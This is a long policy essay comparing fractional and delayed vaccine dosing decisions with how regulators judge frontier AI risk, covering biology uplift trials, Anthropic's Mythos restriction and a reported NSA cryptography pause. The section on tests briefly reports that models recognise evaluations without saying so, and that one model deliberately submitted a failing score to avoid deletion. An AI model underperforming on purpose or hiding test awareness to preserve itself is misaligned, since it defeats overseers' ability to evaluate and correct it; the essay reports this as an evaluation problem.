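- Each injection should contain at least 1,000 units and preferably 3,000, so officials have to know the strength of the batch.
- Staff should inject at least 0.1 millilitres and never dilute the vaccine further to stretch it.
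- Children under two should preferably get a full dose.
- Vials should hold no more than ten full doses, because the vaccine has no preservative and every puncture risks contamination.
- Health workers should keep a personal record of each fractional dose, in case the recipient needs a full one later.

A fractional dose also didn't count towards the vaccination certificate that some countries require of travellers. WHO staff considered it an ethical duty to learn as much as possible, as quickly as possible, from any use of smaller doses.

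In August 2016 the Congolese government offered a fifth of a dose to about 7.6 million people in Kinshasa, the capital, over ten days. Pregnant women and children under two got full doses. *Public health round-up* reports that the campaign needed about 10 million syringes and more than 40,000 trained vaccinators, and reached over seven million people. Giving 7.6 million people a fifth of a dose each takes about 1.5 million full doses. If the national plan's 10.5 million people included Kinshasa's residents, full doses for the other 2.9 million would have brought the total to 4.4 million, within the 5.8 million available.

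Casey and colleagues took blood from people at six of the vaccination sites before the injection, a month later and a year later. Of the 493 who had no antibodies beforehand, 482 (98%) had them after a month. After a year, 97% of all participants were above the threshold. Doshi, Mukadi and colleagues (*Immunological response to fractional-dose yellow fever vaccine administered during an outbreak*, 2024) tested 566 of the same people after five years and found that 95.2% were still above it. They left out seven people who had not responded at first and had then received a full dose. Counting those seven as failures lowers the figure to about 94%.

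Protection may not last as long in young children. Among people without antibodies before the campaign, those vaccinated at ages two to five had an average antibody level of 23.6 after five years, compared with 67.7 for those vaccinated between 13 and 49. The threshold is 10, so most of the children were still above it, but by a smaller margin than the older group.

The Kinshasa study had no full-dose group for comparison. Juan-Giner, Kimathi and colleagues (2021) included one in *Immunogenicity and safety of fractional doses of yellow fever vaccines*, a trial that randomly assigned 960 adults in Uganda and Kenya to a full dose or a fifth of a dose of one of the four WHO-approved vaccines. Depending on the vaccine, the share of people who responded to the smaller dose was between 0.9 percentage points lower and 1.8 points higher than the share who responded to the full dose.

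The researchers had decided in advance to accept a response rate up to 10 percentage points lower for the smaller dose. They expected 95% of people to respond to a full dose, and 85% would still be above the 80% immunity needed to stop local spread. This trial therefore based its limit on what a health service needs in an outbreak, unlike the Belgian and Dutch trials of smaller Covid-19 doses.

Kimathi and colleagues later found that 500 units worked as well as the standard 13,803 after 28 days. The response was slower, with 61% of people responding to the smaller dose after ten days, compared with 85% for the standard one. The researchers doubted that the delay would matter much in controlling an outbreak.

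By then Brazil had given fractional doses to almost 17 million people during its 2017–18 outbreaks. In *Yellow fever vaccine* (2017), WHO formally allows countries to use them in shortages too large for the global stockpile to cover, and it now extends this to all four approved vaccines. The argument for the smaller dose still depends on antibody data, because none of these studies was designed to count yellow fever cases.

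### A fifth of a dose against mpox

In August 2022 the United States faced a similar shortage of Jynneos, the mpox vaccine made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. Marks (2022) estimated in *Review Memorandum* that 1.6 to 1.7 million Americans were at high risk. Giving each of them two doses would take 3.2 to 3.4 million doses, about twice what the country expected to have by the end of the year.

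The FDA relied on a trial that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government research institute, had sponsored and published in 2015. Researchers randomly assigned 167 people to the standard two injections of 0.5 millilitres under the skin and 191 to two injections of 0.1 millilitres into the skin, four weeks apart. Skin contains many immune cells, so a small amount of vaccine there can provoke a strong response. All the participants were aged 18 to 38.

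Peak antibody levels were nearly the same in both groups on all four laboratory tests. On the test least favourable to the smaller dose, the confidence interval extended to levels about 1.4 times as high with the standard injection. The trial could therefore rule out a large loss of antibodies but not a small one.

Nobody had measured how well even the full dose prevented mpox in people. The FDA had licensed Jynneos based on antibody levels in people and an experiment that exposed vaccinated macaques to the virus. If one-fifth of the dose produced the same antibody levels, the evidence for it was almost as good as for the full dose.

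### Objections and side effects

Bavarian Nordic's chief executive, Paul Chaplin, wrote to the government on 9 August, the day of the authorisation. He objected that fewer than 200 people had received the injection into the skin, that it caused more reactions, and that 20% of recipients had not had their second injection, according to CIDRAP's *Fractional monkeypox vaccine dosing comes under scrutiny*. The Independent reported that he thought it would be prudent to do more studies first. David Harvey, who heads an association of American sexual health officials, said the approach raised "red flag after red flag", according to KRDO's *Letter obtained by CNN shows FDA defended new monkeypox vaccine strategy*.

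Chaplin preferred to delay second doses, which Pfizer would not endorse for its own vaccine in 2020. His letter gave safety reasons. His company may also have had a commercial reason, because a delay postpones sales whereas a smaller dose can eliminate them, but this is conjecture.

He was right about the reactions. Redness affected 99.5% of people injected into the skin and 81.4% of those injected under it, and itching affected 89.0% and 48.5%. Two weeks after the second injection, 44% of those injected into the skin still had redness, and more than a third had slight redness or hardness after six months. Pain was less common with injection into the skin, at 65.4% against 91.0%. The rate of severe reactions depended on the definition. With the trial's limit of 30 millimetres, above which any patch was classed as severe, the rates were 74.9% for injection into the skin and 46.7% for injection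 under it. With the FDA's usual limit of 100 millimetres, they were 5.8% and 7.8%.

His worry about missed second doses was not borne out. *Demographic Disparities in Mpox Vaccination Series Completion, by Route of Vaccine Administration* reports that in California 60.2% of people whose first injection went into the skin came back for a second, compared with 58.8% of those injected under the skin. About 40% of each group missed the second dose, which was a bigger problem than the choice of injection.

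Clinics also had to get five doses from a vial labelled as a single dose. In a letter to health workers, the FDA (2022) warned that the yield would vary with the needle and syringe, and that staff had to throw away an opened vial after eight hours. Many staff had to learn the technique from a training video. Chaplin complained that state officials had "inundated" his company with questions that the government could have settled before the announcement. But the plan left plenty of room for waste. There were enough vials for half the standard doses needed, so getting two injections from each vial, rather than five, would have covered everyone at risk.

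### Why the FDA still refused to delay second doses

Several state health authorities had proposed delaying the second mpox dose by three to six months, and some places abroad were already doing it. Marks gave three reasons for refusing. No clinical study had shown that one dose protected people for several months. One dose produced about a ninth as many antibodies as two (an average of 16.9 against 153.5). Giving everyone a first dose would have used up the supply, leaving nothing if more people turned out to need the vaccine.

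Replying to Chaplin, the FDA (2022) added that people with one dose might feel a "false sense of reassurance", much as it had argued about Covid-19 in January 2021. It again offered no evidence that this would happen.

*Estimated Effectiveness of JYNNEOS Vaccine in Preventing Mpox* later compared 309 people who had mpox with 608 similar people who did not, and put the effectiveness of one dose at 75.2% (interval 61.2% to 84.2%). At that level, one full dose for everyone at risk would have prevented more mpox than two for half of them. Marks was still right to prefer the smaller dose, because it allowed two injections for everyone and left vaccine in reserve.

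### How the smaller dose performed

*Monkeypox Virus Infections After 2 Preexposure Doses of JYNNEOS Vaccine* describes 271 mpox cases that doctors reported in fully vaccinated Americans up to May 2024. Among patients with complete records, 22% had received both injections into the skin, 32% both under it (the standard method), and 46% one of each. These shares can't show how effective each method was without the number of people vaccinated each way. The median time to infection was longer after two injections into the skin (363 days) than after two standard ones (263 days), but this difference is also hard to interpret, because people who had two standard injections probably tended to have them earlier, when the virus was spreading faster.

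At a hospital in Rome that used both methods in 2022, researchers measured antibodies against the mpox virus itself in 225 people. Neutralising antibody levels were about 1.2 times as high after the skin injections, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Reactogenicity and Immunogenicity Against MPXV of the Intradermal Administration*. People were not assigned to the two methods at random, but the result agrees with the 2015 trial.

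Mpox vaccine later ran short in Africa, where a new emergency began in 2024. Supplies for several countries were dwindling in June 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Letter to Bavarian Nordic* (2025). Doses one-fifth the usual size could stretch them in the same way, if clinics have trained staff and the right syringes.

### The FDA's decisions of 2021 and 2022

In January 2021 Peter Marks and the FDA's commissioner turned down half doses of Moderna's Covid vaccine, and 19 months later Marks recommended a fifth of the usual dose of the mpox vaccine.

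| | Half doses of Moderna's vaccine, January 2021 | Fifth doses of Jynneos, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the smaller dose | Antibodies in about 200 people | Antibodies in 191 people |
| Evidence for the full dose | Illnesses counted in a trial of over 30,000 people | Antibodies in people, protection in macaques |
| Supply | Clinics had used about a third of the doses delivered | Enough for half the people at high risk until the end of the year |
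| Who proposed it | Moncef Slaoui, in a television interview | NIAID, in a formal request with trial data |

Differences in prior testing do not fully explain the two decisions. Researchers had tested the mpox regimen and had not tested delayed second doses of Covid-19 vaccine, but Moderna had already tested two half doses of its Covid-19 vaccine in a group about as large as the one that received the small mpox injections.

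The two vaccines differed more in the evidence for the full dose. Moderna's full dose had a measured efficacy of 95%, and in January nobody knew how much of that, if any, people would lose by taking half doses. The efficacy of a full dose of the mpox vaccine had not been measured.

The documents show that the shortage also mattered. Emergency authorisation requires that no adequate, approved alternative be available. Marks concluded that the licensed mpox regimen was not an adequate alternative because the supply would run out before everyone at risk had been vaccinated. In January 2021 the FDA published no count of people and doses.

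The FDA had also said in 2021 that it would wait for manufacturers to produce data supporting a change. In 2022 it accepted data from a government institute and went ahead despite the manufacturer's objections. So Marks could act without a company's support when someone else had run the trial.

Other explanations are conjecture. The FDA may have been more willing to experiment with a vaccine for under two million people than with one for the whole adult population, where a loss of public trust would have done more damage. It may also have learned from the criticism it received in 2021. But Marks did not mention Covid-19 in his memorandum. He also rejected delayed doses for much the same reasons as before, although Britain's results were known by then.

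The shortage alone probably would not have changed the 2021 decision. By that February, vaccine was scarce in the United States and the half-dose antibody results were available, but the FDA did not authorise half doses for first courses.

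## What regulators can know about frontier AI before harm occurs

The officials who changed a vaccine's schedule or dose all had a trial of that vaccine to start from, even if that trial had tested a different schedule or measured only antibodies. Officials deciding about a new AI model usually have much less. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an evidence dilemma in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Early rules may not work or may do harm, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting could make it impossible to limit the harm if AI capabilities suddenly leapt ahead.

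Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do or explain how it produces its answers. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what data they trained a model on and how it performed in internal tests. Competition and slow law-making worsen the dilemma, because the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years.

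The JCVI faced a similar choice in December 2020, but it could at least see the harm of waiting, because Britain was recording tens of thousands of infections a day. With AI, nobody knows how much harm a delay would allow or how well an early rule would work.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies write and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. Newsom wanted an approach based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor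 argued that policymakers should not act on predictions of an AI catastrophe because there are no past data to calibrate them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all of these critics and replies that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a system can work well for years before it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

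Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain one.

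In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a middle position. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies, and they asked for a blueprint that matched policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues found this agenda too vague to act on, and pointed out that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to industry. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Members of the group later made more specific proposals, including outside testing before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. These proposals overlap a good deal with Casper's list, and both Bommasani and Casper helped write the 2026 international report.

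Casper and colleagues have the better argument on process rules. A requirement to report incidents is a small burden if the risk turns out to be small, and without it nobody may find out how large the risk is. But they are too quick to call the burden of misdirected paperwork "practically negligible", since reports help only if a government employs people who can assess them. They also leave open how much evidence is enough in the hardest cases, which are substantive rules such as an emergency order that delays or restricts a model.

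Transformer, a publication on AI policy, favours if-then commitments, which set out in advance the protections a company must add if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability. These commitments depend on tests that can detect the capability.

### Tests, incidents and their limits

Capability tests provide the most evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of British government tests of more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Like the JCVI, several companies acted that year before anyone had run the relevant trial, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

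High test scores show that a model can answer questions, but not what people can do with the answers. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Some tests use multiple-choice questions that a model can get right through shortcuts, and no set of tests can cover every future use. In one medical study, models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real consultations.

A low score can mislead too, because some models can tell that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. In another experiment, a model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.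 If a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, the tester learns little about how it behaves elsewhere.

Incident records avoid this problem because they come from real use, but they are sparse. Bengio and colleagues find good documentation that criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how often this happens. Companies have also reported state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Outsiders often depend on what a company chooses to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and according to Casper and colleagues, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. For the worst harms, a lack of recorded incidents is only weak reassurance, since regulation aims to prevent even the first one.

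### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. They are the closest equivalent to the vaccine trials, because the good ones assign participants at random. Most have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of dangerous biology that involved 15 teams or 30 experts, and laboratory studies with 8 and 10 people.

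In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

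Participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five exercises that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. Staff told participants the goal of each exercise but not how to reach it. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers had registered their main outcome, which was completing all three core exercises: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

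Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded, just as Public Health England's estimate for one Pfizer dose was uncertain because so few people fell ill. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

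Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the exercises estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the main result, so it carries less weight.

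The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA exercise, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat could find more uplift.

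Their finding makes it unsafe to assume that novices' lack of practical skill will keep the risk low. But the people who picked the right materials were probably more capable or careful than the rest, so the 41% can't be used to estimate how well a novice with a better model would do. Moderna's figures for people who had only one injection have the same weakness.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and coding problems in biology and reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large gain, but it did not carry over to the laboratory in 2025. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also describes the evidence on uplift as mixed, with larger effects in digital analysis than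 in physical work.

### What experts expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This ranking is uncertain because the groups were small.

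The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because the trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models. It did not cover experts, who may have more to gain from AI, or the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

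### Why trials lag behind models

The trial ended in August 2025 and Active Site published it in February 2026. That month METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, posted the reflections of a researcher who had helped to run it. AI companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Four people had worked on the trial full-time for over a year, designing and piloting the exercises, getting ethical approval and recruiting. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the leading sets of biology test questions. The researcher thought the scarce resource was skilled staff.

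Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and, in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, recommend shared libraries of tasks so that each team doesn't have to start from scratch. These libraries would shorten preparation, but novices would still need eight weeks to learn.

Companies fill the gap with quicker studies. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection compared how well novices could plan dangerous work when using Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study involved no laboratory work and that the result was not statistically significant. The company used the result as one input to its risk assessment, and has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

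A METR researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quick tests can be trusted. Between trials, a company would release models based on the quick tests, then tighten safeguards if a trial later showed a problem. The researcher considers this tolerable only where a release can be reversed and the stakes in the meantime are not too high.

### Vaccine evidence and AI evidence

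The table compares the evidence for delaying Pfizer's second dose with the evidence on novices using AI for biology, one of the best-studied risks of frontier AI. The comparison is an inference from the two sets of studies.

| | Delaying Pfizer's second dose, December 2020 | Novices using AI for biology, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised data | More than 43,000 people | 153 people in the largest laboratory trial |
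| What researchers counted | Cases of the disease itself | Laboratory exercises, several steps short of harm |
| Events behind the key estimate | 2 and 18 | 4 and 5 |
| Gap to extrapolate across | Nine weeks | Newer models, abler users, real attackers |
| Mechanism | Immune memory, familiar from other vaccines | Researchers cannot reliably explain a model's outputs |
| Earlier products | Decades of vaccines given in several doses | Models a few months or years old |
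| Behaviour in tests | The vaccine works the same way in a trial as in a clinic | Some models recognise tests |
| Who holds the data | The manufacturer and, in confidence, regulators | Mostly the developer |

Both cases involve few events, indirect measures and company data that outsiders cannot fully check. AI developers keep much of their information to themselves, and the JCVI saw AstraZeneca's data only in confidence. British officials still had an advantage, because the law required manufacturers to show their data to a regulator before selling a vaccine.

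The lack of a mechanistic theory for AI matters more than the size of the trials. Pfizer's trial provided no evidence about protection from a single dose at week 8, but immunologists could explain why a sudden collapse would be surprising. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a new model will be unable to do. The record of earlier models shows that capabilities usually improve, but not which ones or when. An official who extends a result from one model to the next therefore has less support for the inference than the JCVI had when it extrapolated from week 3 to week 12.

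Indirect measures are also harder to interpret. Fitting a curve for AI like the one Khoury and colleagues fitted for vaccines would require several models with known test scores and known amounts of harm, and for catastrophic misuse there is no harm to plot. The nearest substitute is forecasters' judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Such estimates are useful because they record in advance how much a result should matter, but nobody can check them against outcomes.

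Regulators would also be slow to discover a mistake about rare harms. Britain could measure how well one vaccine dose worked within weeks because infections were common. But suppose that AI doubled the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.6%. The average wait for the first one would fall from about 330 years to about 170, so ten years without an outbreak after a release would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. Fraud and hacking, however, happen often enough for a regulator to count them before and after a rule changes, so evidence about them could come to resemble the vaccine data.

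### Wider use and tighter limits

First-doses-first gave more people access to a vaccine on less evidence than its makers wanted. Most emergency measures for AI instead restrict access, by delaying a model or limiting who can use it. Both sides of the AI debate could therefore cite the vaccine decisions as support.

People who want faster deployment could point to the FDA, which counted the risks of changing the dosing schedule but not the risks of keeping it. A regulator that holds back a medically useful AI system until every study is done may also lead to deaths that nobody counts. People who want precaution could instead point to the JCVI, which acted despite the missing trial. On this view, politicians who demand proof of harm before regulating AI are repeating the FDA's mistake.

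The case for deployment leaves out the evidence Britain already had. Pfizer's vaccine had succeeded in a large trial, and the remaining question was when to give the second dose. A new AI model that nobody has adequately tested for a serious danger is more like a vaccine before its trial, which no British official proposed giving to the public.

The case for precaution has a different weakness, which is that estimates of the harm it aims to prevent vary enormously. With vaccines, uncertainty did not change the choice between plans for people at equal risk, because one dose each was better at both ends of Public Health England's interval. For AI, the middle half of forecasters' estimates of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If AI doubled the risk, the expected extra deaths in a year would be about 5 at the low end and 1,000 at the high end, counting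 only 100,000 deaths per outbreak. A hypothetical restriction that caused 100 deaths by delaying medical uses would therefore seem justified to some forecasters but not to others. The forecasts drew closer together after the trial, which is a reason to run more trials.

The vaccine decisions support the claim that the existing arrangement, whether free release or a ban, has drawbacks and needs defending like any other option, but they don't support a general preference for deployment or restriction. They also show the value of being able to change course, as Britain did when Delta spread and after the reports of blood clots.

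AI models differ in whether their release can be undone. If people reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, so the vaccine example favours release with close monitoring, provided that tests suggest misuse is unlikely and the benefits are real. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. For a powerful open-weight model with an unresolved danger, a short delay is the choice that officials can still undo, so the precautionary reading of the example is better. Reversibility matters for the restriction too, because a temporary order can become permanent if nobody has the power or the incentive to lift it.

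## Emergency decisions about AI in 2026 and who could make them

In 2026 American companies and officials restricted frontier AI at least three times before anyone could measure the harm they were trying to prevent. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld from the public a model with unusual hacking ability. By the autumn, AI companies had stopped some research on code-breaking, reportedly at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. The vaccine decisions suggest asking, for each restriction, who decided, on what evidence, over what objections, and who would check the results and end the measure.

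### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. More than 40 other organisations joined them, according to mythos.one, a website about the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the model could be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it on their own products.

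Anthropic relied mainly on its own tests when it restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued gains on hacking puzzles and a significant gain on multi-step simulated attacks.

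Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute's researchers could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems. Even if it works only on weak targets, it could do a lot of damage, because many hospitals and small companies are poorly defended.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted one who complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe, though a few weeks without one is weak evidence about a rare danger.

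The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Recorded flaws rose sharply under Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and nobody could say how many flaws an older model would have found for the same money.

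On 9 June, two days before Epoch AI published this review, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, which lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners. The company had never planned a general release of Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted users eventually to be able to deploy such models safely. The restriction had lasted nine weeks. Anthropic set no end date in advance and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

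The nine weeks were meant to give software makers a head start, but it is doubtful how much they gained. By November, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger may be missing some repairs, but the gap is large.

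Like the JCVI, Anthropic was rationing a scarce good. The JCVI published a ranked list of priority groups and its reasoning. Anthropic chose its own partners, and the best-known ones were large companies that could already afford good security. This was defensible, since billions of people use those companies' software, but no outsider had a say in the choice.

The practice spread to OpenAI, which said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The think tank IAPS urged policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

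### The code-breaking findings

Encryption protects online banking and private messages. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster way of solving them can weaken systems already in use worldwide.

In July Anthropic published two findings its researchers had made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened a new digital signature scheme, and neither affected any system in use. Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer and autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

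Accounts of what happened next conflict. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, all three companies have paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) described restricted access to the findings and new safeguards on the companies' models, but did not mention a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one. Nobody has published an order, so companies and courts have nothing to challenge.

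The evidence is secret too. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a separate release from that day, in which the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". Both descriptions can be accurate if the danger is some years away, since spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

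The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, released an assessment. NIST (2026) was still confident in its post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and urged organisations to move to them much faster. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST had assessed only the research that Anthropic reported, apparently some papers Anthropic had published on 30 November. NIST did not seem to be addressing the secret findings that had caused the alarm. The public had only the companies' word that those findings did not affect the new standards. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy.

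The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the best-known case against slowing down, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she thought the findings called for faster preparation but did not show that current encryption was failing. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her to support their view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that industry and independent experts also warned that controls would harm national security.

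Goldwasser's argument is strongest for encryption that is not yet in use. The July finding, for example, exposed a weak signature scheme before anyone depended on it. For encryption already in use, a discovery helps defenders only once they can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to new encryption but expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer. Until then, spies could steal each new finding, and American officials reportedly feared that China would do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

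A pause doesn't remove the weaknesses, though, and it has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison overstates the damage, because the companies paused one line of research, not model development. The delay would still matter if Chinese researchers kept working on code-breaking during it. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

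No end date is public. Reuters reported that the NSA had proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The American government also tried to control encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

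The JCVI also kept a company's data confidential, but it published its decision, its reasons and its efficacy estimates. In the code-breaking case, outsiders can't confirm that anyone made a decision.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

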